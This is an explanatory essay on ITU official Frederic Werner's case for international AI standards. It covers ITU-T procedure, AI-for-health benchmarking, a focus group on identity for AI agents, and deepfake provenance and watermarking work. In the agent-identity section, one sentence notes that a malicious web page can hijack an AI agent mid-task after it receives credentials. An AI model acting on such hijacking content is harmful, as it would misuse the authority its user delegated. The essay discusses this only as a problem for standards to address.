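# Frederic Werner's public case for international AI standards and the ITU's role in making them

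## Who is Frederic Werner, and why does he say AI needs international standards?

Frederic Werner is an official at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Since at least 2023 he has argued in interviews and on panels that trustworthy AI needs international technical standards, and that the ITU can bring together the people whose needs those standards should meet. A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how a product, system or process should work and how to test or manage it. Following one is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Governments, companies and professional bodies are writing such standards for AI.

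Werner is chief of strategic engagement at the ITU's standardization bureau and chief of strategy and operations for AI for Good, the ITU's programme for applying AI to development problems. He helped create the programme's summit, which began in Geneva in 2017. According to RegHorizon's *Frederic Werner*, his background is in communications and industry associations. He ran communications and programmes at ETIS in Brussels, and before that marketing at the European Organization for Conformity Assessment. He has degrees in business and in telecoms technology. On the IoT For All podcast in 2023, he said he wore "two hats", a "standards making hat" and an AI for Good one. The first label slightly overstates his role, since the ITU's members write its standards and Werner's job is to bring people to them.

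The ITU dates from 1865 and also coordinates radio spectrum and satellite orbits. Its members are 194 states and some 1,000 companies and academic institutions, according to ITU's *Inside one of the most important global digital technology gatherings this year* (2026). Its standardization sector is called ITU-T, and Werner's bureau is the sector's secretariat. ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations, and more than 6,000 are in force. Almost everyone uses Recommendations E.160 to E.169, which cover the international telephone numbering plan. Because phone companies follow that plan, a caller anywhere can reach Switzerland by dialling 41 after the international prefix.

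### The case as he makes it

The line Werner repeats most is that AI is too important to leave to the experts. He credits the idea to the experts themselves in Huawei's *To make AI truly inclusive, don’t leave it to the experts*, an undated interview that mentions the arrival of generative AI. He used the line again in July 2025, in GZERO Media's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide*, and in February 2026 on the *Regulating AI* podcast, as The American Bazaar reported.

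On IoT For All, Werner listed questions that he thinks fast-moving companies don't naturally ask. Does a tool work equally well for men and women, for children and the elderly, for people with different skin colours or with disabilities? Would it work at all where electricity and water are unreliable? He said the industry's habit is "build it and we'll fix it after". He argues that people outside the industry run into these failures first, so somebody should collect their requirements and pass them to those who write standards. In the Huawei interview, he describes the ITU as a "funnel" for doing this.

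That is a persuasive account of where requirements come from, but it is less certain that AI for Good hears everyone. In July 2026 the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The commission had no members from civil society or academia, and an open letter objected, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

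The many people involved will also disagree about what counts as good. Werner's answer is the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals and 169 targets that UN member states adopted in 2015 for the year 2030. He called them "a kind of lighthouse" in an interview at the World AI Cannes Festival in early 2023, which Pizzuto wrote up in *Frederic Werner talks AI for Good*. He made the same point on IoT For All, conceding that the goals won't solve everything but arguing that they save a lot of time. They probably do save time in choosing projects, because a health programme can point to a target instead of debating what counts as good. They are much less useful for writing a standard, because no target specifies how accurate a diagnostic app must be. The goals can also conflict. ITU's *Action-oriented community building*, an article from around 2022, cites a study which found that AI could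 help with 134 of the targets and hinder 59, and the goals provide no way to weigh those benefits against the harms. The goals also cover only the next four years.

Werner also draws on history. In Pizzuto's paraphrase of the Cannes interview, he says that people neglected privacy and security during the dot-com boom, and that discussing AI now could produce guardrails before the mistake is repeated. That is a fair point, but the boom lacked mandatory privacy and security requirements, not standards in general. It ran on TCP/IP and HTTP, the protocols that let any computer exchange web pages with any other.

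In the Huawei interview, Werner counts more than 700 guidelines on AI governance and contrasts Europe's leaning toward consumer protection with the American preference for free markets. He still sees "more commonalities than differences" between countries, since no one wants unethical AI or unsafe autonomous cars. That is true, but it doesn't help a drafting committee much, because countries disagree about how safe the cars should be, at what cost and on whose authority.

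Events in 2026 have weakened this part of the case. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that AI policy must stay national and local, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock*. By July, Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, had told Stokel-Walker that consensus had become much harder to reach. In August, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described the two largest AI powers as moving further apart. The US government does support some standards work. In New Delhi it presented plans that included an AI Agent Standards Initiative under its own Department of Commerce, so the disagreement is at least partly over who should write the standards.

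Werner seems to have narrowed the claim. In New Delhi he recalled a meeting in Geneva the year before with ministers from over 100 countries, and said "there's a lot of things they couldn't agree on". He named two exceptions, the shortage of AI skills and the spread of deepfakes.

### New Delhi, and what changed

Werner's clearest statement of why standards matter is in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Indias AI Leap Policy to Practice with AIP2* (2026). He was speaking on 20 February 2026, on a panel that the consultancy Access Partnership convened to launch a playbook for spreading the use of AI in developing countries. Access Partnership's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* calls it the flagship session of its week. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, gave an opening talk and left. Werner stayed on with Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, and Brando Benifei,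 an Italian member of the European Parliament and its co-rapporteur on the AI Act.

Werner's first example was an Estonian startup whose mobile phone software estimates blood sugar from the sound of a person's voice. It is still a pilot, but it could make life much easier for people with diabetes. Werner then asked "what else can it tell about you?" It might reveal how late you stayed up, or whether you are on medication or had too much wine. He wants such tools to be safe and secure and to respect human rights, and he sees standards as one way to "bake that in", though "not the only solution". Governance texts such as the AI Act are ambitious, but somebody still has to turn them into practice, and Werner said that "the devil is in the details and standards have details". Products from different makers and countries also need standards to work together (interoperability), and he would use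 those same standards to carry the ethical requirements. The ITU's official wording is firmer than his. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, its 2025 report, says in the foreword that principles "must be embedded in the standards we develop".

Werner recorded the *Regulating AI* podcast at the same summit. According to Cartwright's *AI for Good in a fragmented world*, he said there that "Access must be paired with skills, standards, and safeguards". His example was mobile money in East Africa, where countries such as Kenya skipped decades of expensive financial infrastructure. He said AI might allow a similar leap, but not automatically. On the panel he was more doubtful about the parallel and said he hadn't made up his mind.

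Skills come first in that list, and apparently in his priorities too. Although Werner wants standards, he chose education when the moderator asked how he would spend a billion dollars on spreading AI in developing economies. The American Bazaar quotes him calling the skills gap "probably the most urgent thing for the global leaders to think about".

Werner gave standards a larger role in his New Delhi remarks than in his 2023 interviews. In 2023 he mostly described them as groundwork (surveys of gaps, benchmarks and ways of sharing data) for AI for Good projects. By February 2026 he was presenting them as the way to get from governance texts to working products, and he could cite a summit series and a database that the ITU had set up with partners.

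The public emphasis then shifted again. An ITU podcast before the July 2026 summit did list standards among its themes. But in GZERO Media's *Empowering local communities using AI* (2026), from the summit, Werner talked about optimism in developing countries, local languages, skills and edge AI, meaning models small enough to run on nearby devices. "Where you look is where you go," he said, urging people to invest in useful applications and not only dwell on risks. GZERO's summary doesn't mention standards. His colleagues made the case for them. Seizo Onoe, who directs the bureau where Werner works, wrote in *AI for Good 2026* that standards need to keep pace with AI agents. In September Werner spoke to GZERO again at the UN General Assembly. The description of GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026) gives its subject as the opportunities and risks of AI's next phase, and attributes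 no position on standards to him. None of this shows that Werner changed his mind, since interviewers choose the questions and GZERO's were about access.

### From a principle to a test

Werner's case depends most on turning a shared principle into a detailed document. He often mentions phone apps that detect skin cancer, for example, and he wants AI tools to work equally well for people of every skin colour. To write that into a standard, a committee would need a test set (photographs with known answers), a metric (a number computed from the app's answers) and a threshold that separates a pass from a fail.

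The committee gathers 2,000 photographs of moles, half from people with lighter skin and half from people with darker skin. In each half, biopsies have confirmed 200 cancers and 800 harmless moles. The app's results are below.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 184 of 200 (92%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 7 points |
| Harmless moles flagged by mistake | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | none |
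| Correct answers overall | 904 of 1,000 (90.4%) | 890 of 1,000 (89%) | 1.4 points |

If the threshold is a gap of at most 5 points, the app passes easily on overall accuracy but fails on sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, even though the photographs are the same. Most people would pick sensitivity as the metric because a missed cancer can kill. That choice is a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and it can't be settled by testing the app on photographs.

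With only 200 cancers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point gap in sensitivity runs from roughly 1 point to 13. The app therefore fails if the maker has to show that the gap is under 5 points, but passes if the tester has to show that it is over 5. The committee must decide who has the burden of proof. It must also decide how many skin-type groups to test. Dermatologists often use a scale of six skin types, and six groups would need far more photographs than two.

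The maker can close the gap by making the app flag moles on darker skin more readily. The app might then catch 184 cancers on darker skin, the same as on lighter skin, but flag 144 harmless moles instead of 80. Sensitivity would be equal, but people with darker skin would get 64 more false alarms. The maker could also equalize sensitivity by making the app worse on lighter skin, so the standard needs a minimum score as well as a maximum gap.

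Even if the app has equal error rates for both groups, its alarms can be less reliable for one of them. Suppose it catches 92% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless moles in both groups, but cancer is present in 1 in 100 of the moles that lighter-skinned users photograph and 1 in 1,000 of those that other users photograph. Then about one alarm in 12 is a real cancer for the first group, and about one in 110 for the second. When the underlying cancer rates differ, only a perfect app can equalise both its error rates and the share of its alarms that are real cancers.

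A common test would give a hospital manager facing hundreds of apps a way to "measure apples with apples", as Werner puts it in the Huawei interview. He is also right that standards have details, but settling those details means making value choices. Stokel-Walker writes that "Whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy". This weakens the claim that countries mostly agree already. It supports the slogan about experts, since a statistician has no special authority to decide how many needless biopsies are acceptable to catch one cancer.

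### Voluntary standards and enforceable rules

A well-chosen threshold achieves nothing if sellers can ignore it, and Benifei made a similar point in New Delhi. He complained that standards arrive too late, though he isn't against them. The AI Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, needed only guidelines to take effect. Under its rules for high-risk uses, however, a regulator can't judge whether training data are adequate or cybersecurity is sufficient until a standard sets the parameters. Benifei said those standards were "sometimes deliberately delayed" because some companies did not want them, and he called for a time limit. He named no company and cited only what people involved in the process had told him.

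He also objected to governments replacing regulation with "mere voluntary ethical frameworks". If they do, he said, "I'm not sure we are getting anywhere". He worried most about countries with fragile institutions, where AI can easily be used for mass surveillance. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) supports his objection, finding that the summit's declaration contains guiding principles but no means of enforcement.

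Events also support his point about delay. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed its main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and moved a further deadline to August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it tied the new timetable to the availability of standards, though this doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose.

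The best reply on Werner's side is that a voluntary standard may not stay voluntary. ITU standards are voluntary, as Bogdan-Martin had told the same audience, but the ITU describes its Recommendations as non-mandatory "until they are adopted in national laws". A health ministry can also refuse to buy any skin cancer app that hasn't passed the test, possibly without a new law. Metzger told Stokel-Walker that standards give a company credibility and access to markets. Adams said on the panel, partly as a warning, that finished standards become binding in their own way, particularly on the technical side.

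The reply works, but it concedes most of what Benifei was asking for, because the statute or purchase contract makes compliance mandatory, while the standard defines what counts as compliance. The ITU's success with telephone networks is also harder to repeat with AI than one might hope. The ITU attributes the high compliance with its Recommendations partly to the fact that they guarantee interconnection. If a phone company invented its own numbering, its calls wouldn't connect, so nobody has to police it. But an app that misses more cancers on darker skin still runs and sells, and the patients whose cancers it misses may never learn why.

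Standards of that second sort need someone who can check compliance and refuse. A global regulator won't do this. Stokel-Walker reported that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. That leaves national authorities and large buyers, who are often weakest in the countries AI for Good most wants to reach. Adams, answering the billion-dollar question, said she would fund information regulators and competition and human rights commissions.

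## How does a problem become an ITU standard, and who gets a say?

In Werner's account, the process starts with problems that doctors, farmers or disaster agencies bring to the ITU. Temporary bodies called focus groups work on those problems, and the result, he told Huawei, "eventually finds its way into the international standardization process". That outline is right, but most of the work comes after the focus groups, and far fewer people take part in those later stages.

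### The route to a Recommendation

The process usually begins with a study group, a standing committee of ITU members that drafts Recommendations in one technical area. Werner's 2024 slides, *Overview of ITU Standardization Sector (ITU-T) Activities*, list ten study groups. Those most concerned with AI are Study Group 13 (future networks), Study Group 17 (security) and Study Group 21 (multimedia). According to ITU's *Circulars*, Study Group 13 now oversees a focus group on networks built around AI, Study Group 17 oversees one on AI agents, and Study Group 21 oversees one on robots and other embodied AI.

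A study group creates a focus group when it wants to explore a subject before writing standards for it. Anyone can join for free, according to ITU's *AI/ML (Pre-)Standardization*. The participants work out which standards exist, where they overlap and what is missing (a gap analysis). They also collect use cases and write reports, which they approve by consensus, revising each text until nobody sustains an objection. Then they send everything to the parent study group, which doesn't have to turn any of it into a standard.

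The members are in charge from here on. A government, company or university that belongs to the ITU proposes a new work item in writing. Study Group 17 accepted 71 of 78 such proposals at its June 2026 meeting (ITU, 2026). A subgroup, which the ITU calls a Question, then drafts the text over several meetings.

The ITU approves a draft standard by one of two routes. For mostly technical texts, the study group consents to the draft and members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantial problem, the draft becomes a Recommendation. For texts that may affect regulation or policy, the ITU consults all its member states first, and the study group approves the text at a later meeting only if no government delegation opposes it.

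Study Group 17 uses the slower route for most of its AI security drafts. In June 2026 it judged "Security requirements for AI systems" ready for consultation, but its next full plenary isn't until late January 2027, so the finished draft waits about seven months. Approval isn't guaranteed. At the June meeting the group approved ten texts on this route and declined to approve an eleventh, a guide to implementing digital watermarks.

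### Five years on AI for health

Werner's main example of the funnel at work is health, the subject of his remark about "apples with apples". Suppose one company reports that its skin cancer app is right 95% of the time, and another reports 88% for its own. The first may have tested its app on sharp clinic photographs of common cases, and the second on blurry phone pictures from rural patients. The app with the lower score could easily be the better one, and a hospital manager can't tell which is better from the brochures.

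A fair comparison requires the same photographs for both apps, and neither company can have seen them, because a developer with the test answers can train the app on them. A focus group that the ITU ran with the World Health Organization (WHO) worked on this problem. Its leaders proposed in The Lancet in 2019 to run companies' software on undisclosed test data, so that the scores would be comparable and hard to game.

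The group worked from 2018 to 2023 under Study Group 16, which has since merged into Study Group 21. According to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the group's task was to develop "a standardized assessment framework" for AI that helps with diagnosis, triage or treatment. By July 2023 it had reached its 19th meeting, documented in ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S) of the Focus Group* (2023). Two months later, ITU's *Updated list of FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023) showed which deliverables had been published and which still awaited online approval.

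The focus group's 36 deliverables covered ethics, regulation, technology and clinical evaluation. ITU's *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists publications that include a glossary, a text on ethics and governance, and guidance on using AI in the COVID emergency. A subgroup on dentistry wrote a checklist for authors and reviewers of dental AI research.

Werner told Huawei that the focus group had "created a system where you can actually test the performance" of algorithms. In the abstract of the final report, ITU describes the output more modestly as guidance, best practices and benchmarking procedures for particular uses. The focus group produced the common test as guidance rather than as a Recommendation, since only a study group can take a text to approval.

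On 5 July 2023 the ITU, the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which took over the focus group's work, according to ITU. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* says the field needed "a long-term institutional structure". That seems sensible, because test data go stale and a temporary group can't keep replacing them. Health ministries probably also listen more to the WHO than to a telecoms agency. Still, Werner's account ends with an international standard, whereas much of this work went to a body that promotes and supports AI in healthcare.

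ITU study groups still write standards that touch on health. In June 2026, for example, Study Group 17 opened a work item on AI agents in public health services. It concerns security threats to those services, so it would not help the hospital manager find out which app misses fewer cancers.

### Identity for AI agents

The newest focus group deals with software that acts on people's behalf. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to book a flight for under $400. The airline's computer has to establish who runs the program making the request, whether a real customer authorised it, and whether that authority covers this fare. A malicious web page can also hijack the agent partway through the job, after it has received its credentials.

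Websites already prove their identity with digital certificates that follow X.509, a Study Group 17 Recommendation. In a November 2025 TelecomTV interview, *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the study group and works for the chipmaker and software company Broadcom, described X.509 as essential to secure web connections. But an ordinary website certificate gives the airline no information about the customer's spending limit or what the agent has done so far.

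Study Group 17 approved the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI in June 2026. ITU (2026) announced it on 9 July at the AI for Good summit, with Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi as co-chairs. Under its terms of reference, the group is to produce designs that let an agent prove its identity, frameworks for granting, continually re-checking and withdrawing trust, and metrics for judging trustworthiness. Suggested topics include payments, where Mastercard and Visa have their own projects, and what a record of delegated authority should contain.

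The group's remit excludes the protocols that agents use, national digital IDs, and AI governance. The last exclusion is a little surprising, because the ITU spoke of "meaningful human control" when it launched the project. In practice the group can study how a person intervenes in a system or how to keep an audit trail, but apparently not whether an agent should be making a given decision.

The ITU scheduled the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris, and no results seem to have come out in the days since. The second is scheduled for 19 January 2027 in Geneva, the day before Study Group 17's plenary opens.

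The order of events doesn't fit a funnel very well. By late June, Study Group 17 already had 25 work items on agentic AI, according to ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), which it sent to internet engineers. It had opened 17 of them at that month's meeting. The other eight were in development before June, so members were drafting some of these texts at least six months before the open focus group first met. None of the 25 had become a Recommendation. One is a data model for agent identity, which is close to the center of what the focus group is supposed to explore. The terms of reference leave the two chairs to resolve any overlap case by case. They also raise the possibility of turning the focus group into a standing platform for collaboration. The group may prove more useful for that, and for recruiting experts, than for producing first drafts.

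### Who writes the drafts

Werner acknowledges in his slides that the rules on who can take part differ between the stages, describing focus groups as "open-to-all" and study groups as "membership-driven". A company normally pays about 32,000 Swiss francs a year for full ITU-T membership. A university pays about 4,000, or half that if it is in a developing country. Werner's slides also mention reduced fees for start-ups, small businesses and companies of any size in developing countries. The chair of Study Group 17 can let outside experts take part for free.

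For most organisations, the fee is probably a smaller cost than the staff time and travel. To follow Study Group 17 from June 2026 to January 2027, a delegate needs time for a plenary in Geneva, a working week in Chongqing, two online plenaries and another long meeting in Geneva, plus any subgroup meetings in between. Remote access helps with some of this, but someone still has to pay an engineer to read the drafts and improve them.

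The June 2026 meeting drew 410 participants from 54 countries. Members submitted 221 written contributions. In its summary, ITU breaks these down by region and splits some of them between countries.

| Region | Contributions | Share | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 172.9 | 78% | South Korea 78.3, China 72.6 |
| Europe | 28.5 | 13% | United Kingdom 18.5 |
| Americas | 9 | 4% | Canada 6 |
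| Africa | 8.3 | 4% | Ghana 2.5 |
| Arab states | 2.3 | 1% | Kuwait 1 |

The summary gives the Asia-Pacific share of contributions as 83%, but its counts work out to 78%. South Korea and China together account for 68%. The United States, home to many of the companies that build the leading AI agents, accounts for one of the 221 contributions.

According to the Digital Watch transcript, Rachel Adams objected in New Delhi that standard-setting has "always been dominated by those with the time and the resources" to take part. She also distrusted the goal of global consensus, because making systems compatible can mean that everyone adopts one region's rules. She gave the example of the EU's data protection law, which she said had a limiting effect in Africa.

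The figures support her on Africa, which has more than a quarter of the ITU's member states and supplied 4% of the contributions. They also cast doubt on the usual view of Western dominance. Taddei told TelecomTV that ITU participation is "mostly Asian based". He said China had asked him to promote the study group in the West because it needed evidence that the standards were global. He has had some success, with Amazon joining and Google proposing its first work items, though this had not shown up in the American count by June.

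Counting documents is a crude way to measure influence, and in one respect it understates what small countries can do. On the slower approval route, a single government delegation can block a text but a company can't, so Ghana has more formal power over an AI security Recommendation than Google or any other company. But a veto does little to help a country get something into a standard. A health ministry that needs software to work on cheap phones with intermittent electricity has to get that requirement into the draft, so it needs someone at the meetings early on.

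Adams asked for deliberate funding, leadership positions on committees, and co-authorship. The ITU's general answer to such complaints is its Bridging the Standardization Gap programme. According to Werner's slides, it aims to improve developing countries' ability to "access, participate, develop, and implement" ITU standards. The ITU also runs regional groups, and in May 2026 it held an online workshop on bringing African participants into Study Group 15, which deals with transport and access networks.

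The evidence is better for implementing standards than for developing them. Taddei said that about 30% of African countries had started to adopt X.1060, a Recommendation on how to organise a cyber defence centre, and that Japan had paid to promote it there. By his account, the standard grew out of work at his former company, Symantec, and a parallel project in Japan. Adams, however, was asking for Africans to write more of the text of standards. In August 2026 the ITU announced an evaluation of the programme, which could usefully measure the share of contributions from developing countries.

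### Too early or too late

Werner thinks there is a right time to set a standard. "Standardize too early and you stifle innovation," he told Huawei, and if you do it too late, "you might get negative consequences". This is hard to disagree with, partly because it gives no way to tell whether it is too early or too late to standardize something.

The health work probably came somewhat late. When it began in 2018, most medical AI programs were trained for a single job, such as reading one kind of scan. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by the time the group finished the next year, doctors and patients were asking general-purpose chatbots all sorts of medical questions. A benchmark for mole photographs doesn't test how well chatbots answer them. The principles behind the benchmark hold up better, since a chatbot should still be tested on questions it hasn't seen.

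Agents are moving faster than medical AI did. Taddei said agentic AI "took us all by surprise", so standards bodies started overlapping projects before they could coordinate. Onoe, the ITU's standardization director, wrote in July 2026 that automated traffic had passed half of the internet's total much sooner than anyone expected, although that figure also includes simpler bots. Companies are deploying agents without waiting for a standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that many organisations can't say how many agents they run or what each one is allowed to do.

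In New Delhi, Werner conceded that people don't often put "lightning speed" and standards development in the same sentence. As a counterexample, he cited the response to the UN's Global Digital Compact, which called for coordination on AI standards in 2024. The ITU and its partners launched a series of summits in less than three weeks, though arranging a summit is much easier than developing a standard.

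As a rough projection, if the agent focus group needs two years, less than half the time the health group took, it will report in late 2028. With another year for drafting and half a year for approval, the first Recommendation to come out of it would arrive in 2030. Study Group 17's own drafts could be ready much sooner, starting with the AI security text that may come up for approval in January. The study group therefore has a good reason not to wait for the focus group, even if going ahead makes the open stage matter less.

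Some parts of the work can also be standardized early and still last. X.509 dates from 1988, before the web existed, and it has lasted because the need to prove who holds a key hasn't changed much. A format for recording that a person gave an agent permission to spend $400 might also last. A benchmark for normal agent behaviour probably won't, since what counts as normal changes with each generation of models. Taddei said at the launch that the group was "deliberately taking the time to get the foundations right", which seems a reasonable bet for the identity work.

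Speed works against Werner's other aim, however. Adams noted that standards are slow on purpose, because committees need to bring in a lot of expertise. People who aren't yet taking part need time to find funding, learn the procedure and write a first contribution. If Study Group 17 rushes its agent standards, it will probably have to rely on the members who already write most of its drafts.

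## What has the ITU's joint work on deepfakes and content provenance produced?

At the AI for Good summit in May 2024, Werner said the ITU wanted to develop standards against misinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake pictures, video or audio, usually made with AI). His example was watermarking, "basically an invisible signature or a digital fingerprint". According to UN News' *Global AI summit tackles misinformation and deepfakes* (2024), he said a watermark could show whether someone had altered a photo, recording or video, or whether AI had generated it.

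This soundbite gives a general audience the basic idea, but watermarks, fingerprints and signatures are separate techniques, and none of them can do everything he described.

### Watermarks, fingerprints, signed records and detectors

A watermark is a signal that software hides in an image's pixels or a recording's sound. Suppose an image generator hides 100 bits (ones and zeros) in every picture it makes. An unmarked picture will match about 50 of them by chance, and fewer than one unmarked picture in a billion will match 80 or more, so a detector can safely use 80 as its threshold. If compression flips 10 bits, 90 still match and the detector finds the mark. If an attacker flips 40, only 60 match and the detector misses it. Lowering the threshold to 60 would catch that picture but also flag nearly 3% of all unmarked ones.

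Finding the watermark is good evidence that a particular generator made the picture. It is little help in detecting later changes, because engineers design this kind of watermark to survive them. A missing watermark doesn't show that the picture is real, since many generators don't add one.

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content itself and compares with a database. Nobody can strip it out, because it isn't stored in the file. But it works only if somebody registered the original, and a match shows only that two pictures are very similar. A photograph of a flood may still match the original after someone pastes a body into it.

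The signature in Werner's phrase belongs to a third technique, the signed provenance record. A camera or editing program records what it did and computes a hash, a code that changes completely if the picture data changes. It then signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record belongs to that exact file. ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024) calls such records "tamperproof" in its summary, which is too strong. The body of the document explains that altering a record leaves evidence, but that anyone can delete the whole record.

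A valid signature also doesn't prove that the scene was real. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its authenticity service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera hadn't taken.

Classifier detection is the only one of the four methods that needs no cooperation from the person who made the file. Developers train a program on real and fake examples until it can detect signs of a fake, such as odd reflections in the eyes or the absence of the tiny colour changes that a pulse causes in a living face. This method is useful when a file has no provenance record. The payments company Ant Group told the ITU's 2025 workshop that attackers feed fake faces into hacked cameras during online identity checks, the ITU reported.

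Detectors often fail on fakes made with methods missing from their training data. Their accuracy scores can also mislead. If 1% of pictures are fake, a program that labels every picture real is 99% accurate.

### One photograph, from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer in a flooded town uses a camera that attaches a signed record of the time, place and camera model to each picture. A newspaper editor then crops and brightens one of the photographs. The file no longer matches the camera's hash, but the editing program adds a second signed record that lists the changes and links to the first. A reader on the newspaper's website can check both records.

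Then somebody shares the photograph on a social media platform. The platform compresses it again and deletes the metadata, which many platforms do partly to keep people's locations private. The photograph reaches the viewer without its record. An AI-generated picture of a flood would also have no record if the program that made it added no marks, so the viewer can't treat a missing record as a sign of fakery.

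The newspaper could have prepared for this by adding a watermark containing an identification number or by registering a fingerprint. The viewer's software could then use either one to look up the lost record in a database. According to the ITU, none of the three techniques is durable enough alone, but a combination can be.

The recovered record is still weaker than one that arrives attached, because the hash doesn't match the compressed copy. The viewer has to compare the picture with the stored original to see whether anyone has added a body. Somebody must also pay for the database, and the platform has to show people that a record exists. Much of this needs agreement between competing companies, which is a reasonable job for a standards body.

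### What AMAS is

The ITU held a workshop on these techniques on 31 May 2024, and its main outcome was a decision to set up what became the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS). The ITU convenes AMAS under the World Standards Cooperation, its partnership with the standards bodies ISO and IEC. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* lists the group's aims as providing a forum, mapping existing standards, finding gaps and supporting government policy.

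The work has three parts. One maps the technical standards, another publicises what the various bodies are doing, and the third connects those bodies with governments. Alessandra Sala, who runs AI and data science at the picture agency Shutterstock, chairs the work. Participants include Microsoft, the human rights group WITNESS, a research academy under the Chinese government, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes the best-known format for provenance records.

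Werner's connection to AMAS is organisational, since its secretariat's coordinator works in the ITU bureau's strategic engagement department, which he heads. The technical pillar's leaders are Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, who presented C2PA's format at the 2024 workshop, and Touradj Ebrahimi, who chairs the JPEG committee. Both know the subject very well, but they are mapping standards that they promote or help to write.

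AMAS doesn't issue standards itself, so a company can comply with a standard that AMAS lists but not with AMAS. Its 2025 papers carry a disclaimer that they were prepared by the secretariats of the three organisations, were not formally approved, and should not be treated as official standards.

### The papers of 2025 and 2026

AMAS launched its first two papers on 11 July 2025, according to a press release reprinted by EEJournal (2025). The technical paper also appears, with a Japanese translation, as the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*. It describes 34 standards and specifications and sorts most of them into content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers (codes for keeping track of a file), rights declarations and watermarking. By the paper's own labels, 22 had been published (one only as a temporary document),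 nine were in progress and three had barely begun.

This is useful as a directory, but the selection is loose. One entry is a 2012 review article about watermarking medical scans. Another is robots.txt, the file website owners use to keep automated programs away from their pages. The file matters to creators who don't want AI companies to train on their work, but it doesn't help someone work out whether a flood is real.

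The paper is weaker on gaps, though finding them was one of its purposes. Its conclusion calls for reconciling overlapping standards and exploring new watermarks for synthetic media, but doesn't list what is missing. The status labels are more informative. The only entry on grading deepfake detectors covers just video and was unfinished. An IEEE standard for testing how well watermarks survive was also unfinished, and its nearest finished equivalent was a set of MPEG evaluation tools from 2004. So a newspaper choosing between two detectors in 2025 was in much the same position as a hospital manager choosing between two skin cancer apps.

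The policy paper, *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025), recommends a framework for regulators called Prevent-Detect-Respond. Prevention covers labels, watermarks, provenance records and public education. Detection covers tools for finding manipulated media, and response covers penalties, ways to dispute a claim, and blocking sites that keep hosting offending material. The paper also advises regulators to take part in standard-setting and to consider a certification scheme for authentication tools. Its checklists include practical questions, such as which content a rule covers, whether it is mandatory and who will enforce it.

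These are sensible questions, and a small country's regulator could save time by starting from them. But the recommendations don't settle the hardest ones, such as whether measures should be voluntary or mandatory. They also don't call for regulators to stop platforms from deleting provenance data, which is how the flood photograph lost its record.

AMAS published a second pair of papers in 2026, an updated technical paper and a survey of the laws emerging in different regions. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala presented them as a move from describing the problem to tracking laws and standards as they change. She argued that neither detection tools nor regulation can solve the problem alone, and that deepfake laws should formally include media literacy.

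The July 2026 summit also featured three projects from a one-year AMAS programme for young researchers. Sala's *From deepfakes to digital trust* describes a five-step routine for judging suspicious content, an interactive map of national rules, and a checking tool called AMITO that works on Telegram and WhatsApp. When a user forwards a picture or video, AMITO examines its metadata, its provenance record and any signs of manipulation, then explains the evidence and how uncertain it is. This is more helpful than just a verdict of "fake" or "real", and it reaches people in apps they already use. Sala gives no figures on how often AMITO is right. The map's creators also plan a "compliance passport" based on C2PA, which would let software read which legal rules apply to a file as it crosses borders.

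### Which standards do the technical work?

The July 2025 technical paper gives the status of the most relevant standards as follows.

| Standard | Publisher | Purpose | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | C2PA | Signed provenance records for any media | Published |
| ISO 22144 | ISO | ISO's version of Content Credentials | In progress |
| JPEG Trust, Part 1 | ISO and IEC | Provenance and other signs of trustworthiness, mainly for images | Published, second edition in progress |
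| JPEG Trust, Part 3 | ISO and IEC | Overview of image watermarking | Just begun |
| H.MMAUTH | ITU | Signing video streams | In progress |
| H.VADS | ITU | Grading services that detect fake video | In progress |
| X.ig-dw | ITU | Guide to implementing watermarks | Temporary document |

Content Credentials and JPEG Trust overlap. Content Credentials record what happened to a file. JPEG Trust can use such records along with other evidence, and it lets people set their own criteria for trusting a picture. For example, a newspaper might require a signature from a known camera, while someone sharing holiday photographs might not.

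H.MMAUTH would authenticate video streams, as the camera did the flood photograph. A broadcaster would sign the stream with a private key, and the viewer's device would check it with a public key from a trusted third party. This could help when someone circulates a fake government announcement, but only if viewers' devices make the check. A related project by the ITU, ISO and IEC would add provenance messages to the data inside compressed video.

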